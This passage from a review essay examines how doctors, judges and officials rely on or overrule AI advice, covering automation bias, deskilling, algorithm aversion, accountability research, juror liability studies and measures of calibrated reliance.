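Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one in the last block, so participants followed its wrong advice 42% of the time. Judging before seeing the advice did not help; in the last block, people who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice immediately. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI's advice was lower than the accuracy of the unassisted first answers, which did not decline significantly over the experiment. So people were giving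 up correct answers they had already reached.

Few participants noticed that the system had got worse. Afterwards, six people (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Ratings of trust and confidence suggest why. Among people who judged first, confidence in their initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, although those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves before they questioned the system. As the arithmetic above shows, participants may have been reasoning soundly from a figure that was no longer true.

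People who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better, which agrees with what Spillner and colleagues found among people predicting which students would drop out. The result also suggests that anchoring on the AI's answer wasn't the main problem here.

The experiment has clear limits. The researchers collected the data between October 2023 and May 2024, when fewer doctors had much experience of AI. The task was artificial because participants had no patient to examine and almost no clinical information, and few real systems would decline from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and nobody can tell how much of the last block's result came from the mismatched graphs. A real failure might be easier to notice because the doctor would have the patient in front of her, or harder because it would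 probably be smaller and come on a busy day.

AI can also change how sure people feel without changing what they see. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their mammogram readings, or their confidence in them, after seeing AI output. They changed readings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

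Misplaced self-doubt undermines accountability by weakening people's judgment and, in turn, their ability to give reasons for their decisions. Consider a doctor who correctly diagnoses cancer but abandons the diagnosis because an AI system gave a different result. She can tell a tribunal the good reasons she had for the diagnosis, but the only reason she can give for abandoning it is the system's result.

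### Loss of skill

The other mechanisms affect how a doctor uses her abilities, but over a longer period she may lose some of them. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a system that highlights possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

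The researchers did not assign AI to centres at random, and patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also does not show whether a decline would last or whether a few weeks of practice would reverse it. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, the same kind of system raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while in use. A clinic could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain of that size, as long as the system is available and works.

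A doctor who has lost the skill to find a growth herself can't tell when the software has missed one. Van Zyl adds that people who depend on AI to validate their thinking may lose the ability to reflect on it, and so find their decisions harder to explain or defend. Much of the evidence for this comes from outside clinical work and is less direct than the colonoscopy figures. One survey of 666 people found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but this could be because weaker critical thinkers use the tools more. The concern is more plausible for trainees, because a student who has always had the software's reading beside the film might never learn to work out and explain for herself what the film shows.

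### When people disregard the algorithm

People do not always follow algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human judgement that can persist even when the evidence clearly favours the algorithm. Which of the two prevails seems to depend on the type of task and how much of it the machine does. The paper also examines a child maltreatment hotline where a fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were experienced workers doing their ordinary job, and they had information from the call itself, which participants in most laboratory studies do not have.

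Disregarding an algorithm can also make decisions worse. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, but physicians who could use it scored only 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, which would again be anchoring, but on their own answer instead of the machine's. Clumsy prompting could also explain the result, and Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither.

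Some people hardly use the system at all. In a British trial of AI stethoscopes in general practice, low uptake limited what the devices could achieve. This is under-reliance in the sense that patients miss out on correct findings, but it need not reflect distrust. A doctor may not use a device because it is slow or adds steps to a short appointment.

Doctors who receive a language model's assessment in ordinary practice may judge more independently of it than laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with the notes of those whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence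 that they checked them, because a physician who adopted a sound assessment could write much the same note as one who reached the same conclusion alone.

How often people follow an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of whether they check it. If a doctor accepts a share *a* of the system's correct advice and a share *b* of its incorrect advice, more trust will tend to raise both shares, while checking raises the difference, *a* − *b*. That difference is zero for a doctor who accepts everything and for one who rejects everything, so neither shows any checking. The hotline staff did well by this measure because they followed wrong scores less often than right ones.

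### A judge and a risk score

The most careful evidence from real high-stakes decisions comes from a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for the judge to see the assessment in about half of cases, chosen at random.

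The first analysis by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) then examined whether the decisions had become more accurate, using 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25% when the judge had.

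Percentages calculated from the paper's counts show that the judge moved toward the algorithm's recommendation whether it was for cash bail or release. When the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the algorithm recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. Even after seeing recommendations for cash bail, the judge overruled them almost half the time.

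Accuracy is harder to measure. If the judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment gets round this when the aim is only to compare the two sets of cases. Apart from chance, both contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of them in one set, fewer must face cash bail unnecessarily there. It follows that

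change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not.

Researchers can observe both terms on the right. "Offend" here includes missing a court date as well as committing a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation brought the judge into closer agreement with the algorithm but did not change the judge's error rate. The decisions it changed were about as likely to get worse as better.

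They also estimated that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. So the judge's disagreements with it had value. This is the best example in the literature of a person who considers an algorithm's advice without simply deferring to it. The study covers one county, uses interim data, and treats needless cash bail and a mistaken release as equally bad, which not everyone would accept. But the wider evidence is similar. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that little is known about how judges respond to them.

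### Following the advice one already favours

An official can overrule an algorithm often and still do so for bad reasons. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in which people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People followed the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments showed no automation bias, meaning no special deference to machines. But people may still have given the advice too much or too little weight.

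In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call *selective adherence*. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference. They did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination at the time, so it remains unclear whether officials in general follow advice selectively.

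The pretrial experiment may show something similar. The 2020 analysis suggests that the assessment may have made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky, though it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The algorithm did not use gender as an input, so if the effect is real, it came from how the judge used the advice.

Selective adherence undermines the reasons officials give more than their ability to notice problems. An official who marks down a minority teacher can cite the prediction as a respectable-sounding reason. A forum that reviews only this file sees an official who followed the advice. It would have to compare many files to discover that the same official ignores such advice about other teachers.

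### Right answers and good reasons

Almost all of these experiments score people on whether they reached the right answer. Accountability also requires that people can justify how they reached it, and they can do either without the other. For example, a doctor who accepts every reading from an excellent system without checking it will usually be right but can offer little justification for her conclusions. Another doctor may examine a film carefully, overrule the software for a sensible reason, and be wrong.

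Good results across a whole programme don't close this gap. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, with no higher rate of false alarms. That is a strong reason for a hospital to adopt such a system. But a woman whose cancer the programme missed could still ask what the radiologist saw on her image, and she couldn't learn that from the trial's averages.

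The trial by Qazi and colleagues came closest to measuring justification, because its graders scored the evidence physicians gave for and against each diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. The planted errors lowered the combined score, so the physicians' stated reasoning may have suffered too. But graders can't tell from a written answer whether its reasons led the physician to the diagnosis or came afterwards from the machine, and nobody questioned the participants about their reasons.

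Sánchez reports a demanding standard from the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol that clinicians should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it. Read strictly, this would forbid doctors to rely on a system's track record, which seems too harsh, since they rely on the track record of blood tests every day. "This system has been right on 96% of such cases" is a real reason, but only if the figure is still accurate. The participants who listened to heart sounds could all have given that reason in the last block, when every piece of advice was wrong and they had no access to the results that would have shown it. In a hospital, a tribunal could fairly ask the doctor what she heard, and ask whoever was monitoring the system why she was still using the old figure.

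## Whether trust and accountability pull against each other

A doctor who trusts an AI system checks less of its work, so she can explain less of the decision if she later has to answer to a tribunal. This problem may come from particular working arrangements, which a hospital could change, or from the nature of trust and accountability. Some argue that the two conflict, while others hold that people can reasonably trust only what is subject to checks. One compromise is for the doctor to trust the system in individual cases while someone else questions the policy of relying on it.

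### Trust and accountability as rivals

The argument for rivalry starts from definitions:

1. To trust an algorithm is to stop questioning its output, as Nguyen holds.
2. To be accountable for a decision is to have to answer a forum's questions about it, as Bovens holds.
3. A person can answer questions about a step in her reasoning only if she asked them herself before acting.
4. So the more steps she leaves to trust, the fewer she can answer for.

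The third premise is too strong, since a doctor can justify relying on a blood test by its track record without having questioned the result. Trust still makes her account less informative, because she could give the same reason to every patient, and the smoker would learn nothing from it about his own film.

Demands for accountability may also undermine trust. O'Neill (2002) argues this about British public services in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. Governments had responded to a supposed crisis of trust with targets, league tables and detailed record-keeping. Doctors complained that keeping records took time they needed to diagnose patients. Hospitals had reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest, even when medical priorities differed. Professionals gathered evidence to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints,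 and O'Neill warned that this was leading to "defensive medicine". In theory they answered to the public, but in practice they answered to regulators, government departments and funders.

A hospital could easily set up the same regime for AI. Suppose it requires a doctor to write down why she accepted or rejected each of a system's 20 contributions to a diagnosis. At 30 seconds each, that takes ten minutes, about as long as physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent on a whole case. If the hospital also counts how often she overrules the system and treats a low count as a sign of carelessness, she has a reason to reject a few harmless suggestions every week.

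O'Neill shows more convincingly that accounting can damage the work than that it drives out trust. Her evidence that it drives out trust is that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as the accounting did, which could have other causes. She also gives good reasons to doubt those reports. People who tell pollsters that they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations, and are cross when the operations are late. Her lectures are also about trust in professionals rather than in software. A doctor who must document everything may lose her managers' trust but still trust the software, perhaps more than before if agreeing with it means the least paperwork.

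O'Neill's aim is well-placed trust, not more trust. She points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and that some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. If scrutiny makes a doctor stop trusting software that misses tumours, nobody should regret the lost trust. O'Neill thinks well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, which has to stop somewhere because no guarantee is complete. So trust and questioning can follow one another, and the rivalry argument is wrong that every question reduces trust.

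O'Neill's alternative is what she calls intelligent accountability. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves, and professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. For the doctor, a senior radiologist from another hospital might go through ten of her AI-assisted diagnoses with her, instead of a manager checking her override rate. Parallel Parliament's *Public Institutions Debate* (2016) records O'Neill telling the House of Lords that accountability sometimes increases trustworthiness, but not always.

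### Trust that rests on checks

The opposing argument is that going without a check is reasonable only when there is some reason to expect good performance, and accountability can supply that reason. O'Neill says the prospect of penalties gives people an incentive to do the work properly, and the findings give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. The smoker cannot test X-ray software himself, but he could learn that somebody independent had tested it and that the hospital would have faced a penalty for a bad result.

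Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argues that democracy encourages a culture of trust by building distrust into its institutions. Fixed terms of office, independent courts and the separation of powers guard against officials who may abuse their position, and citizens who know these safeguards exist take less risk in trusting officials. Sztompka's second paradox is that the safeguards do most for trust when they are used sparingly, only after significant breaches.

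The legal scholar Johann Laux has applied this idea to human oversight of AI. He wants institutions to distrust the overseers, who may lack the skill to catch a system's errors or have bad incentives. He separates overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect, such as the doctor, from those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor. He condenses Sztompka's principles of democratic rule into six that apply to both kinds of overseer. They are mainly for public bodies, but it is easy to see how a hospital would apply them.

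*Justification* would require the hospital to explain why it uses the system and to produce evidence that its doctors can oversee it, for instance by testing whether they catch planted errors. *Periodical mandates* would make it rotate its outside auditors, so that none needs to please the manufacturer to win the next contract. *Collective decisions* would mean that the doctor no longer makes some diagnoses alone. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, so the doctor would need at least two colleagues, and even then a group can amplify its members' errors.

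*Limited competence of institutions* refers to legal powers, not skill. The committee that bought the software should not be its only auditor, and rival auditors could check one another. *Justiciability and accountability* would let the smoker complain, appeal to someone who can reverse a decision, and perhaps sue a negligent overseer. *Transparency* would require the hospital to tell him whether a doctor examines the films or merely signs the reports, and to publish her department's test results in words he can understand.

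Laux accepts that these principles can conflict. For example, a new auditor is harder to capture but knows less about the system. He also expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their skill. This is a serious limitation because most people in the automation bias experiments had no bad motive.

Checks may also increase people's trust in decisions without making the decisions better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two imaginary hospitals that plan treatment with the same AI tool. One automates the plans and the other has doctors review them. Research suggests that people feel more comfortable with the second hospital, but the evidence that human review improves decisions is much weaker. In the article's example, the tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If there are only two possible diagnoses and errors are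 independent, doctor and tool will disagree about 26% of patients, and the tool will be right in 69% of those disagreements. If the doctor always overrules the tool when they disagree, the hospital's accuracy falls to 80%, even though her involvement reassures patients.

Sztompka's second paradox also fits AI badly. Holding safeguards in reserve until a breach appears works if breaches are visible. A minister can't hide cancelling an election, but a missed lung tumour goes unnoticed until the patient falls ill months later. The hospital therefore has to look for failures before it has reason to suspect them. Checks support trust only if they can find the failures that matter and the people who trust the AI can learn the results.

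### Trusting in the case and questioning the policy

Trust and accountability need not compete if trust belongs to the single case and accountability to the policy. A doctor who accepts a result without question makes a decision about one patient, while the hospital decides that its doctors may accept results of this kind. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in 1955 between justifying a practice and justifying an action that falls under it. Hospitals already separate trust and accountability this way in their laboratories. Doctors rarely question a blood count, but technicians regularly test the machine that produced it.

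Some questions about a system can only be answered at the level of policy. Suppose that a hospital rereads a random sample of *n* films that the software called normal, and finds no missed tumours. If the rereading itself is perfect, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the software's miss rate on such films is below

3 / *n*.

With a sample of 300 films, the limit is 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 films. A doctor who rereads a film only now and then will never be able to establish such limits from her own patients.

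Suppose the hospital did all this, and the software misses fewer tumours than its doctors used to, but the smoker's tumour was one of those it missed. The hospital can show him that its policy was sound, and he may accept this but still want to know why his doctor sent *him* home. The software's good average supports relying on it in his case only if he resembles the patients behind that average. His smoking and symptoms made a normal film less reassuring, so someone had to consider whether the policy applied to him. A doctor can do this in far less time than it takes to reread the film, and an audit is no substitute for it.

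If she asked it and found nothing unusual about him, she can reasonably tell him that his case was the kind the hospital had approved the software for. Whoever approved it has to give him the rest of the answer.

Separating the levels has its own drawback, because a hospital learns about a system partly from doctors who disagree with it. If doctors never question the system, the hospital must pay for independent rereadings or follow patients long enough to see who falls ill.

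The solution also suits advisory use better than joint decisions. Software that labels films produces one kind of output, which a hospital can sample and count. A doctor's conversations with a language model vary too much for that. The hospital can still compare the final diagnoses with what patients turned out to have, but it can't easily tell the doctor which kinds of suggestion she may accept without questioning, so she has to question more of them herself.

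### What people do when they must answer for a decision

All three positions assume something about how people behave when they expect to have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under rather narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement. Tetlock later told *The Atlantic*, in remarks that the Association for Psychological Science reprinted, that most forms of accountability don't benefit judgement.

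*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment on how people respond to being held accountable for their views. People who know their audience's views and have not committed themselves to a position tend to adopt those views, because that takes the least effort. People who don't know the audience's views try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said.

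Tetlock told Beck (2017) that in most organisations the people at the bottom answer to the people at the top. If the people at the top chose the software and want it used, a doctor who answers to them knows their view, and it is easiest for her to agree with the software. If the questions begin after she has signed the report, she will probably look for reasons to defend it. She is most likely to think critically when she knows from the start that somebody will go through the case with her, and cannot guess whether that person will side with the software.

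Research on professionals supports the worry that accountable people may try to please their audience. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff of several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts adds that accountability may change what people say they think or how they actually think.

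What people must answer for also matters. Under *process accountability* they must justify how they reached a decision, and under *outcome accountability* they answer only for the result. Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability, although Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, find blind spots in the research behind that preference. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Diagnosis is often complex in this sense, since a shadow on an X-ray means one thing in a heavy smoker and another in a teenager.

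In the largest test, which lasted ten months, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, a hybrid of the two, or none. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Those who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time, but the process group's explanations did more to improve the accuracy of others who read them. The hybrid group made more accurate forecasts than the process group and wrote more useful explanations than the outcome group.

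This supports asking the doctor to account for both her reasons and her results. But the forecasters learned how each question turned out and could adjust. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened to him, so outcome accountability will teach her little unless the hospital tells her.

There is less research on accountability with automation, and Wilkins calls the amount surprisingly small. Much of it comes from one group of researchers in the 1990s. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students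 without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (89 versus 84) because the aid was usually right.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task to test accountability in an experiment published in 2000. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify their speed, or how well they kept the aircraft on course, did not have this effect. Accountability evidently improved checking when students had to answer for a result that checking improves. A hospital that mainly asks its radiologists how many films they report in an hour is therefore unlikely to see the same benefit. Checking was also easier for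 the students than it is for a doctor, because they could settle any doubt by looking at a gauge that was never wrong.

The results were less encouraging with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they would be accountable. That is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be the kind who feel accountable. Perhaps airline pilots already feel so accountable for their flights that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing, and the same could be true of doctors. When explaining why they had followed a false alarm, some pilots also remembered warning signs that had not been there. People can therefore give sincere but wrong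 accounts of their reasons, and a forum that relies on their memory would not know.

Accountability could even lead people to follow an algorithm to protect themselves from blame. Chang and colleagues note that following standard practice is prudent for people who expect to have to justify their methods, because they can say afterwards that they did what the guidelines required. Where the guideline is to use the AI, agreeing with it offers the same protection. In a laboratory experiment reported in 2022, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person. Showing that people use machines to avoid blame more often when they expect to be held to account would take an experiment that also varied accountability.

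### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Doctors tend to fear lawsuits more than any other form of accountability, and in the United States the threat of a lawsuit depends partly on what jurors think is reasonable. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and harmed the patient as a result. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Lawyers had worried that liability would deter doctors from following unusual AI recommendations, but these results suggest that it may do so less than they feared.

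In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a case closer to the smoker's. Over 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The table shows the approximate percentage who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56 | 65 |
| The AI missed it too | 50 | 64 |
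| The AI found it | 73 | 79 |

The radiologist missed the same problem in every version of the case. Participants were much more willing to blame her when an AI had found the problem, but not significantly less willing when the AI had missed it too. Nobody asked them to judge a radiologist who rightly ignored a false alarm, because a patient in that situation has no reason to sue. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has an incentive to act on every alarm, including those she has good reason to doubt, which leads to patients undergoing scans and biopsies they don't need.

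Participants in both studies read short written cases without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and many real claims are settled before a jury hears them. But doctors respond to what they believe about juries. A radiologist who hears of these results knows what her audience thinks, and people in Tetlock's experiments tended to conform when they knew their audience's views.

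Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling people how often the AI raises false alarms can weaken this pressure. When participants learned the rate, the share who sided with the brain-bleed patient against a radiologist who had overruled the AI fell from about 73% to 49%. In the lung cancer case, the fall was smaller and not significant. A hospital that measures and publishes its system's false alarm rate would thus give patients evidence about whether to trust the system, and might also make people fairer in judging a radiologist who overrules it.

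## How much trust is right

The standard view in research on automation is that a person's trust in a system should be *calibrated*, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the kind of case at hand. Suppose a hospital's X-ray software calls a smoker's film normal, but the doctor suspects cancer. She can't decide what to do from the software's published error rate alone, because the software may be more or less reliable on films like this one. If this view is right, hospitals should try to match doctors' trust to the software's reliability, rather than simply raise or lower it.

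### Measuring calibration

Researchers commonly measure how often people's final decisions match the AI's, or how often people switch to its answer after first disagreeing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found each measure in eight of them. Neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts of right and wrong answers from seven medical data sets in which clinicians judged each case, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In 1,548 readings of knee MRI scans, the radiologists' final answer matched the AI's 71% of the time. That figure overstates their reliance on the AI, because they had already agreed with it in 67% of the readings before they saw its answer. In the 507 readings where they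 had disagreed, they switched to the AI's answer only 67 times, or 13%. That 13% combines 46 switches that corrected a mistake with 21 that introduced one.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two separate rates in 2023:

correct AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

correct self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

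For the MRI readings, correct AI reliance was 46 out of 284, or 16%, and correct self-reliance was 202 out of 223, or 91%. The radiologists rarely gave up a right answer because of the AI, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. Each rate means little without the other, because always following the AI would make the first rate 100%, and always ignoring it would do the same for the second.

Both rates depend on hindsight. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a system that is right in 95% of such disagreements. She follows it, and this time it is wrong. Her decision counts as a failure under these rates, although it would have been foolish to decide otherwise given what she knew.

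### Trusting too much and trusting in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by asking what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. They define reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the human one. They then compare four scores:

- the *baseline*, which comes from always following whichever of the two is better overall
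- the *benchmark*, which comes from choosing between them case by case as well as the information allows
- the best score open to somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does
- the real person's score

The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the third score and the real score is *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is the better judge and when the person is.

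Suppose a doctor and her software disagree about 100 films. The software is right on 40 of the 50 ordinary films, and the doctor is right on 40 of the 50 that show old scarring. Always following either one gives 50 right answers, while following the software only on the ordinary films gives 80. If the doctor follows the software on 70 films chosen without regard to scarring, she can expect 50 right answers. If she instead followed it on all 50 ordinary films and 20 of the scarred ones, she could expect 68. So compared with 80, she loses 12 right answers by relying on the software too often and another 18 by relying on it for the wrong films.

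Suppose the hospital warns her about over-reliance, and she cuts back to 50 films, the ideal number. If she still ignores the scarring, she can still expect only 50 right answers. She now relies on the AI the right amount, but her patients are no better off.

Something like this happened in one of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions. The reanalysis probably sets the benchmark too high, because it treats the experimental data as the complete truth about the task, though a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

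A doctor can adjust her trust in an AI from case to case only by differences she can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who hands some cases to an AI without reviewing its choices, and who must treat cases the same way if she can't tell them apart. It shows that the algorithm that performs best by itself may be a poor choice for her. For example, if nobody uses a flight-booking agent for business trips, its designer should tune it for personal travel, even if that makes it worse at business travel. A hospital might likewise do better with software that is strongest on the X-rays its doctors would leave to it than with software that has the highest average score.

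### A disagreement worked through

A doctor who knows exactly how reliable she and an AI are must still decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose the AI is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, each is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients, their errors are independent, and half of the patients are ill. The AI classifies a patient as healthy. The doctor, who hasn't seen the AI's result, judges him to be ill.

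If he is ill, the probability of this combination is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If he is healthy, it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. As illness and health were equally likely to begin with, the chance that he is ill is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

The AI is probably right that the patient is healthy. But suppose that missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person. If the chance of illness is *p*, the expected harm is 9*p* from leaving him untreated and 1 − *p* from treating him, so treatment is better whenever *p* is above 10%. His chance of illness is higher than that, so the doctor should treat him even though the AI is the more reliable judge.

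Out of 1,000 patients, 130 would be in his position, of whom 40 would be ill and 90 healthy. Treating them all would cause 90 units of harm, one for each unnecessary treatment, while treating none of them would cause 360, nine for each untreated illness.

With these costs, the best policy for all 1,000 patients is to treat anyone whom either the AI or the doctor calls ill. This gives the right treatment to 85% of patients, compared with 90% if the AI decides alone. Yet it lowers the total cost from 500 units to 230, because it misses 10 ill patients instead of 50. A study that scored only accuracy would conclude that the doctor had made things worse. (A hospital could get some of the same benefit without her if the AI reported probabilities and the hospital set a lower threshold for treatment.)

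The reliability of the AI and the doctor determines the 31% figure, but not the judgment that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only twice as bad, treatment would make sense only above 33%, and the doctor should send the patient home. Two doctors could therefore trust the AI equally and still disagree about whether to treat him, without either being mistaken.

How much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm is a value judgement, and someone has to be responsible for it. That might be the patient if only his own health is at stake, or the hospital if unnecessary treatment takes beds from other people. If neither decides, the developer who sets how readily the software raises an alarm has in effect decided for them. The designers of the lung cancer program that Matthias describes made such a choice when they accepted more false alarms. A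 tribunal can reasonably ask who made that choice and why, however accurate the program is.

The sum also fails if the doctor saw the AI's answer first. Suppose that, when the AI says "healthy", she abandons half of the "ill" verdicts she would have given, whether or not they were right. When both then say "healthy", the chance of illness is 6.9%, rather than the 2.7% we would calculate by treating their opinions as independent. Her remaining disagreements are also hard to interpret. They may be more reliable than before if she gave up only her weaker suspicions, but we can't tell whether she did from her unaided accuracy of 80%. The same problem arises when the AI has seen her answer, as GPT-4 had in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

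The doctor and the AI can also make errors on the same patients when neither has seen the other's answer, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. If both accuracy rates stay the same but the doctor misjudges half of the patients whom the AI misjudges, the chance that the patient in the original disagreement is ill drops from 31% to 25%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence, overlooking that it is partly based on information they already have. A doctor does this if she adds a worrying blood result to an AI recommendation that already reflects it. In the model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse than they would be without AI, and only a more capable one improves them. When the overlap is high, the person should decide without the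 AI's advice until the AI is good enough to replace her.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

*Complementarity*, or synergy, means that a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

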